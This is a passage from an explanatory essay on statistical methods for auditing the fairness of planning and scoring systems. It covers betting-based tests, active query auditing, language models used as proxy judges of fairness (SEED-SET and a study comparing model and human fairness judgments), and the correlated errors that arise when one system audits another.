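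They applied this to COMPAS, Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending, using ProPublica's records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups, defined by race, sex and age, that COMPAS wrongly labelled high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. They flagged younger Black defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25. Comparing only Black and white defendants would have missed those other groups.

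The same method supported part of Northpointe's defence. At 90% confidence, Black defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label, so the label was no less reliable for Black defendants. The better statistics did not determine which of the two measures a court should care about.

The guarantees are exact only for large samples. In one simulated test, bounds that should have held for all groups 90% of the time held 84% of the time with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. Sample size had a bigger effect on how many groups the method could certify. It certified 15% of the groups that deserved certification with 100 cases and 74% with 1,600.

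An auditor that searches for groups itself must also avoid testing them on the data it used to find them. If it looks through thousands of combinations and finds that left-handed pensioners on one street lose eight minutes, a test on the same passengers will nearly always confirm the loss. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to find groups that may be harmed and the other to test them.

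### Looking every day

After the new routes open, the city will want to check on district B regularly, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the auditor tests a fresh sample every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is 46%. The city could fix the number of checks in advance, but then it might have to wait until the next scheduled test to act on strong evidence of harm.

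*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) measures evidence of unfairness with an imaginary gambler who suspects that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it. Her bets make money on average if the system is unfair but not if it is fair, so large winnings are evidence of unfairness.

In the bus case, the auditor could pick one random passenger from each district each day and record a 1 for anyone who loses more than five minutes and a 0 for anyone who doesn't. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

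1 + stake × (B's result − A's result).

With a stake of 0.25, her wealth grows by a quarter on days when only B's passenger loses time, shrinks by a quarter on days when only A's does, and otherwise stays the same. If passengers in both districts are equally likely to lose time, gains and losses are equally likely, and her expected wealth stays at 1 however long she bets.

Suppose 30% of passengers in B and 20% in A lose more than five minutes. She then wins on 24% of days and loses on 14%. Her wealth tends to compound at about 1.3% a day, so it takes about 225 days to reach 20. If the rate in A is instead 10%, she can raise her stake to 0.5 and reach 20 in about 50 days. In general, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of observations she needs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts it based on past results.

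The auditor raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 20, because 20 is 1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose she always stops playing at 20. If the system is fair, her average final wealth can't be more than the 1 she started with. But if she reached 20 in more than one game out of 20, those games alone would bring the average above 1. So her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, which means she can check her wealth every day, or every hour, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

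Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional tests sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only at settings where they also raised false alarms more than half the time. With a correction, they were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 observations. It can also allow for a tolerated gap, so the city could ignore differences of less than, say, five points. But Chugg and colleagues can't guarantee that it will detect a gap that opens for a while and then closes, such as one caused by a month of roadworks.

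A city may not have the money to survey passengers every day, but it will probably receive complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) run a betting test for every group at once as reports of harm arrive. The test checks whether a group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the population. To allow for testing many groups, they multiply the wealth needed for an alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the gambler needs 290 instead of 10. This delayed the alarm only slightly in their experiments, because winnings compound.

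The researchers tried the test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. When they looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. They ran it retrospectively and already knew which side effect to look for, though they point out that early case studies had raised the suspicion by then.

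The number of complaints also depends on how readily people complain. Suppose district B has 20% of the population and files 40% of the complaints, twice its share. If, for the same amount of harm, its residents complain at most 1.25 times as readily as the average resident, Dai and colleagues' formula implies that they suffer harm at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 times as often as average. But residents of a poorer district may complain less readily, because they have less time or don't expect a reply. The test could then fail to flag B even if B suffers most of the harm.

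### Auditing on a budget

An auditor that can choose which cases to examine, instead of taking whatever data arrives, may need far fewer of them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a regulator that sends test applications to a lender's model to estimate how much more often the model approves one group than another. If the applications are chosen at random, the number needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the regulator will tolerate, so halving the error takes four times as many applications.

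Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator knows which family of models the lender's model belongs to. The regulator can then find the largest and smallest approval gaps among the models in that family that fit the answers so far. If the two gaps are far apart, it chooses its next query to bring them closer together. Once they are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of the true gap.

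This also protects against a lender that changes its model after the audit. If the new model would give the same answers to the regulator's queries, its gap must lie in the same narrow range. Random queries don't offer this protection. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, random sampling estimates the gap accurately, but the lender can then shift it by up to 50 points without changing any answer the regulator saw. The best version of their method takes too much computation to be practical, so they also designed a faster one that uses randomness.

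*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses small stand-in models because nobody can list every large language model that fits a set of answers. Its method, BAFA, audits language models that score texts, for example for toxicity. In that case, it measures the difference between groups in how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. After each batch of queries, BAFA trains two stand-ins to match the scores received so far, pushing one towards the largest possible difference between groups and the other towards the smallest. The next batch consists of the texts that the two stand-ins score most differently.

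| Model under audit | Tolerated error | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a deliberate bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with a deliberate bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

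The paper's headline figure of 41 times fewer queries comes from the first row. BAFA clearly needed far fewer queries there, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the 95% interval for random sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The researchers had also built in a large bias for that test. The commercial model is a more realistic test, and BAFA's saving on it was about fivefold at the strict tolerance and under a third at the loose one. The saving at the loose tolerance may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for random sampling (4 to 324 queries) contains all of BAFA's (108 to 188). For the first 100 or so queries on the commercial model, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling.

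BAFA saves queries but uses more computing time, because it retrains the stand-ins after every batch. Hartmann and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. They also say that when the stand-ins differ a lot from the model under audit, the interval they give is a working guide and not a guarantee.

### One plan is not a thousand decisions

Apart from the test for incoming reports, these methods were built for classifiers and similar scoring models. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) likewise describes the statistics of fairness auditing as having developed around fixed prediction models. A lender's model makes thousands of separate decisions, and the auditor can compare many of them with what happened later, whereas Plan 1 is a single decision and the city will see only one outcome.

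District B's 20,000 residents don't make up for this, because a bridge closure affects all of them at once. A survey of 5,000 passengers over 20 days contains 5,000 journeys but only 20 days' worth of weather, traffic and breakdowns. An auditor that treats the journeys as independent will report a margin that is much too narrow. When it uses the bootstrap, it should resample whole days, so that passengers who shared a traffic jam stay together. In the betting test, the gambler's expected winnings under fairness must likewise be zero given everything that has already happened, including roadworks the day before.

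Before the launch there are no passengers to survey, so the auditor's sample consists of simulated futures. This makes the problem of many groups easier, because the auditor can reduce error by simulating more futures. Suppose the exact probability of harm under the travel model is 24% in each of 40 neighbourhoods, just below the flag level of 25%. Simulation error will push about nine of them over the line with 1,000 futures, but almost certainly none with 100,000. However, every guarantee the auditor gives at this stage applies only to the travel model. If the model is wrong about how many people will walk to a new stop, it may be wrong in all 40 neighbourhoods at once.

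The auditor also has to use a different measure, either minutes lost or the share of residents above the threshold, because a bus route can't turn out right or wrong as a classifier's decision about a person can. Cherian and Candès' method can handle either measure. For the query methods, running a detailed travel model would take the most computation. The auditor could use faster approximations to choose which conditions to run, as BAFA does with stand-ins, but the savings in the table come from text scoring and may not apply to travel models.

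The classifier methods fit better if the city audits the planner instead of the plan. A planner that revises hundreds of local timetables a year leaves a record of forecasts and results, which the auditor can use to test whether the planner tends to underestimate losses in poorer areas. That record would also be the best evidence about model error.

### When a gap justifies action

After a flag, the city still has to decide how to respond. Fan and Wang propose a rule for choosing among four responses: mitigate the disparity, collect more data, monitor, or take no action. The choice depends on the size of the measured gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The amount of evidence required varies with the context, such as how serious a mistake would be and whether the decision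 can be reversed.

Two audits that find the same gap can therefore lead to different recommendations. The rule is to recommend mitigation when the interval is narrow and the smaller group has plenty of cases, and to recommend collecting more data when the gap looks serious but there are few cases.

Fan and Wang tested the rule on simulated classifiers, where they knew which disparities were real. Acting on the size of the gap alone had a false-alarm rate of 37% and missed 16% of the real problems. Their rule reduced these rates to about 4% and 5%. It lowered the average penalty for its decisions by only 19%, presumably because waiting and collecting data are penalized too. That figure also depends on the penalties the researchers chose, which were higher for missed bias than for false alarms.

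They then applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. The gap alone would have triggered mitigation in 32 of them, but the rule recommended it in only eight. For the other 24, it recommended data collection in 20 and monitoring in four. Nobody knows which of these recommendations were right, since the datasets don't record whether anyone should have intervened.

The rule performed worst when serious bias was rare. In that case, the calibrated version's loss was 54.5% higher than that of the best possible rule, because evidence built up slowly and the rule repeatedly delayed action. Fan and Wang acknowledge this limit. For rare but serious harms, they suggest deliberately sampling the affected group, using data from elsewhere, or acting as a precaution.

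The same weakness could affect district B. If a rule requires a lot of data before mitigation can be recommended, the city will keep telling residents with few travel records that it needs more data, while it fixes routes for well-surveyed residents. The city can limit this by paying for the extra survey and setting a date by which it will decide with the data it has.

For Plan 1, the doubt is mainly about the travel model, and the city may not find the records of past forecasts that would help settle it. The city could instead open the new routes on trial and keep the old buses ready, since it can reverse a timetable within weeks. It could not reverse a clinic that quickly, so it should want better evidence before building one.

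## Finding unfair cases with a language model as the judge

The methods so far measure harm in cases the auditor already has. When a planner can choose among a million grid layouts, the auditor can't simulate them all, so it first has to decide which ones to simulate. SEED-SET, the method behind the power-grid example at the start, automates that decision. Parashar and colleagues from MIT and the aerospace company Saab presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

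SEED-SET uses a language model as a proxy evaluator, which judges in place of the people whose preferences the researchers have described to it. The model compares two sets of results and picks the one that better fits the description, rather than scoring layouts.

### How SEED-SET chooses the next test

SEED-SET contains two statistical models. The first predicts the measured results of a scenario, such as the cost of a grid layout and how well it serves rural areas. The second predicts how much a stakeholder would like those results. Both are Gaussian processes, which give a prediction for any input and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near cases the auditor has already tested and grows with distance from them.

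Splitting the problem in two makes it easier to learn what a stakeholder wants. A layout of the larger grid takes 40 numbers to describe, but its results take only four, and learning someone's preferences over four numbers takes far fewer comparisons. The split also matches how people judge a grid, since they care whether the lights stay on, not how an inverter is set.

Nobody can supply true scores to train the second model, so it learns from comparisons. For each pair of scenarios, the language model receives a description of the task, both sets of results and the stakeholder's criterion, and it answers 1 or 2. The second statistical model then looks for a hidden score, h, that makes these answers likely, on the assumption that

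P(prefer result 1) = Φ( (h(result 1) − h(result 2)) / (√2 × λ) ).

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and λ describes how noisy the answers are. If λ is 1, two results with equal scores each win half the time, a result that leads by one point wins 76% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 98% of the time.

The search begins with 10 random comparisons. In each later round, a rule selects two new scenarios, a simulator works out their results, the language model picks the better one, and both statistical models update. The rule looks for scenarios x with a high value of

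V(x) = I(g; y) + E[I(h; z)] + E[h(y)].

Here g is the relation between scenarios and results that the first model estimates, y stands for the results of scenario x, and z is the language model's answer. I is mutual information, the expected amount learned about one thing by seeing another. E is an average over the results that the first model predicts are possible, since nobody has simulated x yet.

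The first term, I(g; y), measures how much the auditor would learn about results by simulating x. The companion page *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* gives a formula for it: ½ Σ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the first model's uncertainty about a metric at x, η is the noise in the measurement, and the sum runs over the metrics. With η = 1, a metric with σ = 3 adds 1.15 and one with σ = 0.5 adds 0.11. This term pushes the search towards unfamiliar layouts.

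The second term, E[I(h; z)], is how much information the language model's answer is expected to give the auditor about the stakeholder. It is largest when the second model can't yet predict which results the stakeholder would prefer.

The third term, E[h(y)], is the expected score itself. It draws the search towards scenarios that the stakeholder would probably favour.

Suppose layout P closely resembles layouts the simulator has already run. Its two information terms are 0.1 each and its expected score is 2.0, for a total of 2.2. Layout Q resembles them less, with information terms of 0.6 and 0.4 and an expected score of 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The rule selects Q for testing first, even though the stakeholder is expected to like it less. After that test, the information terms for Q and similar layouts shrink, and P may be tested next. Because the rule adds the terms without weights, the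 balance between learning and seeking high scores depends on the scale of the hidden score.

Parashar and colleagues tested how much each term of the rule contributes, using a simulated drone that decides whether to spray fire retardant on buildings or keep exploring. A search that used only the third term reached higher scores than one that used only the two information terms. The full rule did best, but only slightly better than the third term alone.

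### The power-grid study

The researchers used two standard test networks, one with five buses (grid junctions where lines, generators or customers connect) and one with 30. The smaller network has 10 design variables. Five record whether each location gets an energy unit, and five set limits on reactive power, which the units supply to support the voltage. The larger network has 40 variables, 20 of each kind. A physical simulation calculated the voltages for each layout, and the researchers scored the layout on the four measures described earlier, which they call voltage fairness, cost, priority (service to rural and under-served areas) and resilience.

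GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made all the comparisons. The researchers prompted it to give the most weight to priority, then to cost, and to ignore voltage fairness and resilience. They ran every experiment five times from different random seeds (starting points).

The researchers compared SEED-SET with four simpler methods. One picked layouts at random. Another used a single Gaussian process to predict preferences from the design variables, without the intermediate step of measured results. The other two tried to learn a boundary between preferred and rejected layouts, one with a straight line and one with a curve.

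SEED-SET reached the highest preference scores on both networks. The single Gaussian process did better than random choice on the small network but failed on the large one, where it had to search 40 dimensions directly. Both boundary methods failed on both networks. On the small network, Parashar and colleagues also tried four versions of an existing method called BOPE, which separates learning about preferences from running experiments. The best of these followed a similar trend to SEED-SET but levelled off at a lower score.

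One of the boundary methods may have been able to perform better than the comparison shows. It requires a scoring formula, and the researchers gave it the same one they used to grade the results. They note that it optimised quickly and efficiently with a tuning parameter set to zero, but their reported results use 0.3.

In the conference record, Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines and achieved 1.25 times the coverage. A test case is optimal if its preference score is in the top tenth, and coverage measures how widely the tested scenarios vary. MIT News reports "more than twice as many" optimal cases, which is a stronger claim than "up to twice as many". The coverage scores come from the fire-rescue study, so they are not evidence about the power grid.

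### Good layouts or unfair ones

An optimal test case in the grid study was a layout that served under-served areas well at low cost, so the search was for good plans. According to the appendix, the aim was to identify ways to deploy the energy units that align with ethical preferences, which is a planner's job. The scenarios that SEED-SET varied were the layouts themselves, so there was no separate planner to audit.

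The same method can find bad outcomes if the instructions change. In the fire-rescue study, the prompt defined the preferred scenario as the more difficult one, with more chemical damage and a higher risk of the fire spreading. In a smaller study of route planning, the researchers likewise asked for long routes that pass close to schools and crowds of pedestrians, to stress-test the planner.

For the bus network, an auditor could keep Plan 1 fixed and let x describe conditions such as traffic growth or a shortage of drivers. If the language model were instructed to pick whichever result is worse for district B, the search would move towards the conditions in which Plan 1 harms that district most.

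If 60 out of 100 test cases from such a search show district B losing more than five minutes, the city shouldn't conclude that the probability of harm is 60%, because the search was looking for those cases. To estimate the probability, the auditor still has to draw futures at their real-world rates. But the search could be very good at finding the rare futures that random draws mostly miss. Once it has found one bridge closure, for example, it can go straight to similar ones.

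The study excluded the metric called "fairness", which only measures how even the voltage is across the network. The "priority" metric is closer to what this audit means by equity, since it concerns who gets the service. The more serious gap is that none of the four metrics records income. MIT News says that SEED-SET can pinpoint cases where a grid favours higher-income areas at times of peak demand. Parashar and colleagues use that example to explain why the problem matters, but their grid study didn't test for it. To find such cases, an auditor would need metrics that break down outages by income and time of day.

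### When the prompt and the score disagree

To grade the search, the researchers needed to know which layouts were really best. Since no such record exists, they wrote a formula to stand in for the truth:

score = priority − 0.5 × cost

However, the rule in the prompt was different. GPT-4o had to compare the priority values first. If they were within 0.5 of each other, it had to choose the cheaper layout, even if that layout's priority was slightly lower. Three invented layouts show how the rule and the formula can conflict:

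| Layout | Priority | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.70 |

Layouts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.4 in priority, so the prompt's rule selects layout 2, which is cheaper. The formula selects layout 1, so if GPT-4o follows its instructions on this pair, its answer will count as a mistake.

The third layout makes the prompt's rule circular. Layout 3 beats layout 2, again because it is cheaper and the priorities are close. Layout 2 beats layout 1, but layout 1 beats layout 3 because their priorities differ by 0.8. No score can reproduce this circle, because a score that puts 3 above 2 and 2 above 1 must also put 3 above 1. SEED-SET's second model assumes that a hidden score exists, so it can't learn the rule exactly, though it can treat the contradictory answers as noise.

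How often this happened depends on the scale of the priority metric. The appendix describes the metric as the share of power delivered to high-priority buses but gives no formula or range, so the scale is unclear. If priority runs from 0 to 1, two values drawn independently and evenly from that range would fall within the 0.5 margin three-quarters of the time, and GPT-4o would mostly have been choosing the cheaper layout. If priority runs into the tens, the margin would seldom matter. The code would presumably show which scale was used, but in June 2026 Parashar and colleagues still listed it on their project page as "to be released soon".

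The researchers checked whether their formula matched GPT-4o's choices. They sampled layouts from each search and ran a tournament among them, with GPT-4o picking the winner of every match. TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games, converted the wins and losses into a rating for each layout. This check doesn't assume any particular formula. On both networks, the ratings rose during the search in roughly the same way as the scores from the handwritten formula.

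That is decent evidence that the conflicts didn't ruin the experiment. If GPT-4o had mostly disagreed with the formula, the two trends would probably have diverged. But GPT-4o was the judge in both the tournament and the search, so the check can't show whether a rural customer would have made the same choices.

### Changing the prompt and the model

Parashar and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the details of the language model, this time in the fire-rescue study. They varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), replaced GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, and tried two prompts with vaguer wording. The table gives the average preference score over the last ten rounds and its standard deviation.

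| What changed | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o, original prompt, temperature 0) | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 5.40 ± 0.58 |
| Wording of the prompt | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
| Model | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

The differences are small compared with the variation within each row, so the search seems stable. But the task was easy, because the original criterion required high values on two of three numbers, and any capable model can compare numbers. Three models from one company could also agree because they share errors.

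The auditor doesn't really need a language model for criteria this explicit. A few lines of code could apply the 0.5 rule exactly as written, as part of a test with fixed pass criteria. A language model becomes useful when nobody can write the criterion as a formula.

One of the grid experiments was closer to that situation. The researchers gave the model the concerns of a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator, and asked it to favour the fairest compromise. In one version, both the utility operator and the market operator cared about cost. In the other, only the market operator did. The search produced much cheaper layouts in the first version, but they served priority areas less well.

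So the proxy responded sensibly to what the stakeholders wanted. But the experiment had no standard for a fair compromise, and no community advocate or utility operator was there to accept or reject the result. The outcome also shifted because one more listed party mentioned cost. A city using this method could change the recommended plan by choosing whom to list, for example by entering the bus company's finance and operations departments as two stakeholders and district B as one.

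None of the studies involved research with human subjects. The closest was a test on existing data about how people chose to travel between Sydney and Melbourne, which measured how well the language model could predict who would fly, a different skill from judging what is fair. The researchers showed the model 12 real travellers and asked which of two new profiles was more likely to prefer flying. The profiles it picked resembled real air travellers in party size (1.53 on average, against 1.57) and fairly closely in travel time. However, their average waiting time was 87, against 47 in the real data, and their average income was 63, against 42. Parashar and colleagues attribute these two gaps to the simulator that generated the profiles.

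According to MIT News, the researchers still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios help people make real decisions. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* leaves it to humans, not SEED-SET, to judge whether a system is ethical. It also notes that a survey of real stakeholders could replace the language model without changing the rest of the method. A city could check the language model this way by asking residents to judge a few dozen of the same pairs and comparing their answers with the model's.

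### Whether models judge fairness as people do

If the city tells the language model only to prefer the fairer plan, the verdict depends on what the model treats as fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the fairness judgments of seven language models with those of 150 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. Each person answered 10 questions, and each model answered all 1,500.

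In every question, four people divide ten items, and the respondent is one of the four. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $241 and his own share at $58, slightly less than a quarter. He values the other pirates' shares at $17, $73 and $93. Some respondents said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose between keeping it and swapping with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as a judgment that the share was fair.

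The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. These figures understate the models' performance because people also disagreed with one another. If three out of four people accept a share, a model that always gives the same answer to that question can match at most 75% of them. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's most common answer matched the most common human answer, and found that it did 60% to 82% of the time.

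Larger and newer models did no better. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored highest on both measures, at 67% and 82%. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, scored 61% and 68%.

The model's judgments matched people's most closely when shares were very small or very large, which is also where people agreed most with each other. An auditor could probably rely on a model to detect that a plan gives one district almost nothing. There is much weaker evidence that a model can judge a plan like Plan 1, which reasonable people could argue about.

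The models were also stricter than people. They nearly always accepted shares in envy-free divisions, where nobody would prefer someone else's share. People accepted about half of the shares that met only a looser standard, such as one that lets a share fall short by a single item. Most models accepted far fewer of these, and the advanced reasoning models accepted almost none. Han and colleagues warn that a stricter rule isn't necessarily safer, because a model may reject compromises that the people it represents would welcome. Strictness does less harm in an auditor than in a negotiator, since officials only have to look again at the plans it flags. But if an auditor flags nearly every plan, its flags don't help officials decide where to look.

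### How the question changes the answer

The wording of the question strongly affected both people and models. The table shows how often they judged a share fair under each type of question.

| Respondent | Asked whether the share is acceptable | Asked whether to keep it or swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
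| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The fall from 73% to 31% among people may not mean they changed their minds about fairness, since someone can think her share is fair and still take a better one. DeepSeek-R1's change is harder to explain this way because it went in the opposite direction.

Responses also depended on how much information the question gave. People who saw only their own share accepted comparable shares 80% of the time, and those who saw everyone's accepted them 86% of the time. With the same added information, Phi-4's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 69%, while GPT-5.6-Terra's fell from 33% to 19%. A city that showed an auditor only district B's results could therefore get a different verdict than if it showed both districts' results, and the direction of the change would depend on the model it used.

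Han and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of three of the models, using another language model to label the standard each answer relied on. The standard depended largely on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total or whether anyone else had a better one. When asked whether to swap, they mostly based their answers only on their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. Han and colleagues recommend asking a model to report which standard it used, and an auditor could include this in the explanation for a flag.

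When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

Two attempts to change the models' judgments had little success. In one, the researchers added a sentence describing the respondent as generous or selfish. This changed some answers but didn't consistently raise or lower the rate at which models judged shares to be fair. Describing a community advocate's character may therefore be an unreliable way to make a model stand in for her. SEED-SET depends less on such descriptions because its prompts list what a stakeholder wants.

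The researchers also trained two models further on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mainly by repeating the most common human answer, whether or not the share was fair. Gemma-3-27B lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the swap questions. Han and colleagues think the existing collections of human answers are too small for this kind of training.

The experiment differs from an audit in several ways. The respondents judged their own shares, whereas an auditor judges an outcome for other people. The human answers came mostly from the United States and Canada. The questions didn't include need or past disadvantage, which are the main reasons to worry about district B. A model might do better or worse with a full description of the district, and we can't tell which from this study.

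A proxy evaluator is therefore easiest to trust when the criterion is explicit enough that a short program could apply it instead. A sensible compromise would be for the language model to sort through thousands of pairs and for residents to give their views on a sample, especially those where a change in wording reverses the model's answer.

### Deciding which groups to check

SEED-SET can only find harms that its metrics measure. Parashar and colleagues assume the auditor knows the complete set of metrics in advance, and acknowledge that testing can be inaccurate if one is missing. For example, if no metric counts the minutes lost by people without cars, the search will not look for plans that hurt them.

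Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tried using language models for this earlier step in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, which looked at colorectal cancer in people under 50. Researchers have found that Black, Hispanic and poorer patients are more likely to be diagnosed late and to have worse survival, and that men have worse survival than women. A hospital that uses software to predict who has the cancer would want to check how the software performs for these groups.

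The system has two agents. The first reads medical literature and summarises the known disparities. The second uses this summary to recommend which patient characteristics and fairness measures an audit should use. For example, it might recommend comparing how often the software misses the cancer in each group.

The researchers built the system with three models, of 8, 20 and 120 billion parameters. They ran each in three ways: the model alone, the agent without access to documents, and the agent with retrieval, which lets it search a library and use the passages it finds. The first agent's library held 39 articles on the disease, 22 about disparities and 17 included as distractions. The second agent's library contained definitions of fairness measures.

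They repeated each combination 100 times and compared the output with a reference statement that experts had reviewed. Software scored how similar the two were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | Model size | Model alone | Agent without retrieval | Agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify disparities | 8 billion | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
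| Identify disparities | 20 billion | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Identify disparities | 120 billion | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Recommend measures | 8 billion | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| Recommend measures | 20 billion | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| Recommend measures | 120 billion | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

Retrieval helped models of every size identify disparities. With the library, the smallest model scored higher than the largest did without it, which is encouraging for a city or hospital that can't afford expensive hardware. On the second task, retrieval clearly helped only the smallest model. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned about fairness measures in training. The largest model didn't consult the library in about 15% of its runs on that task.

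It's hard to say how much these gains matter. With 100 runs per combination, even a difference of 0.03 can be statistically significant, but has no obvious practical meaning. Ionescu and colleagues caution that similarity to the reference doesn't directly measure whether an answer is correct. A summary that wrongly claimed women have worse survival than men would share nearly all its words with the correct one and might score almost as well. For an audit, it would be more useful to know how often the system left out a group it should have named.

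The study's results also concern only the advice that would come before an audit, because the system used no patient records and examined no prediction software. The disparities were already in the literature, so the first agent's task was to find and summarise them.

A city could use a similar system to search transport research for groups that often lose out when bus routes change, such as night workers or people who can't drive. This search might have prompted the city to separate the cross-town passengers from the rest of district B. But no published study will mention the 5,000 people who depend on that line, so the city would still have to find them in its own travel surveys or hear from them directly.

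## Whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the first

Parashar and colleagues got much the same results from three OpenAI models, perhaps only because the models make the same mistakes. A city faces the same doubt whenever the auditing system approves the planning system's recommendation. If the two systems tend to go wrong on the same plans, the auditor will approve many of the plans that most needed checking.

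### What a second check adds

Suppose a city has two checks for equity harm, and each misses 20% of harmful plans. The city investigates if either check finds a harm, so a harmful plan gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, that happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful plans.

To see what happens when the misses aren't independent, write down a 1 for every harmful plan that a check misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The correlation between the two lists, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same plans. If each check misses a share p, the share that both miss is

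p² + ρp(1 − p).

p² is the rate of joint misses that chance alone would produce. The rest is the covariance of the two lists, which measures how far their joint misses exceed that rate. It equals ρ times the variance of either list, and the variance of a list of 1s and 0s is p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6%.

| Correlation | Harms that both checks miss | Chance that one check misses a harm the other has missed |
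|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

A correlated check still helps, since 13.6% of harms get through instead of 20%. The danger is that the city assumes the two systems make mistakes independently, believes that only 4% of harms get through, and drops other precautions.

### Twenty-seven programs

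Software engineers have tried to address this problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

The gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it counted as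 finished.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Programs from different universities shared faults, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be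 harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracy. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, raised a different objection in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that life-critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment can show that its failures are independent, and they found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

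A city can more easily measure the correlation between the two systems' mistakes, because an auditor that misses one harm in five fails often enough to provide the data.

Language models have made programs easy to write, and people have begun experimenting again with many versions of one program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### How many votes a panel has

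A city that doesn't trust one AI auditor could run nine and let them vote. The benefit of the other eight depends on how strongly the auditors' errors are correlated.

If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. When every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges whose average would have the same variance. If that number is m, then σ²/m must equal the expression above, which gives

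m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

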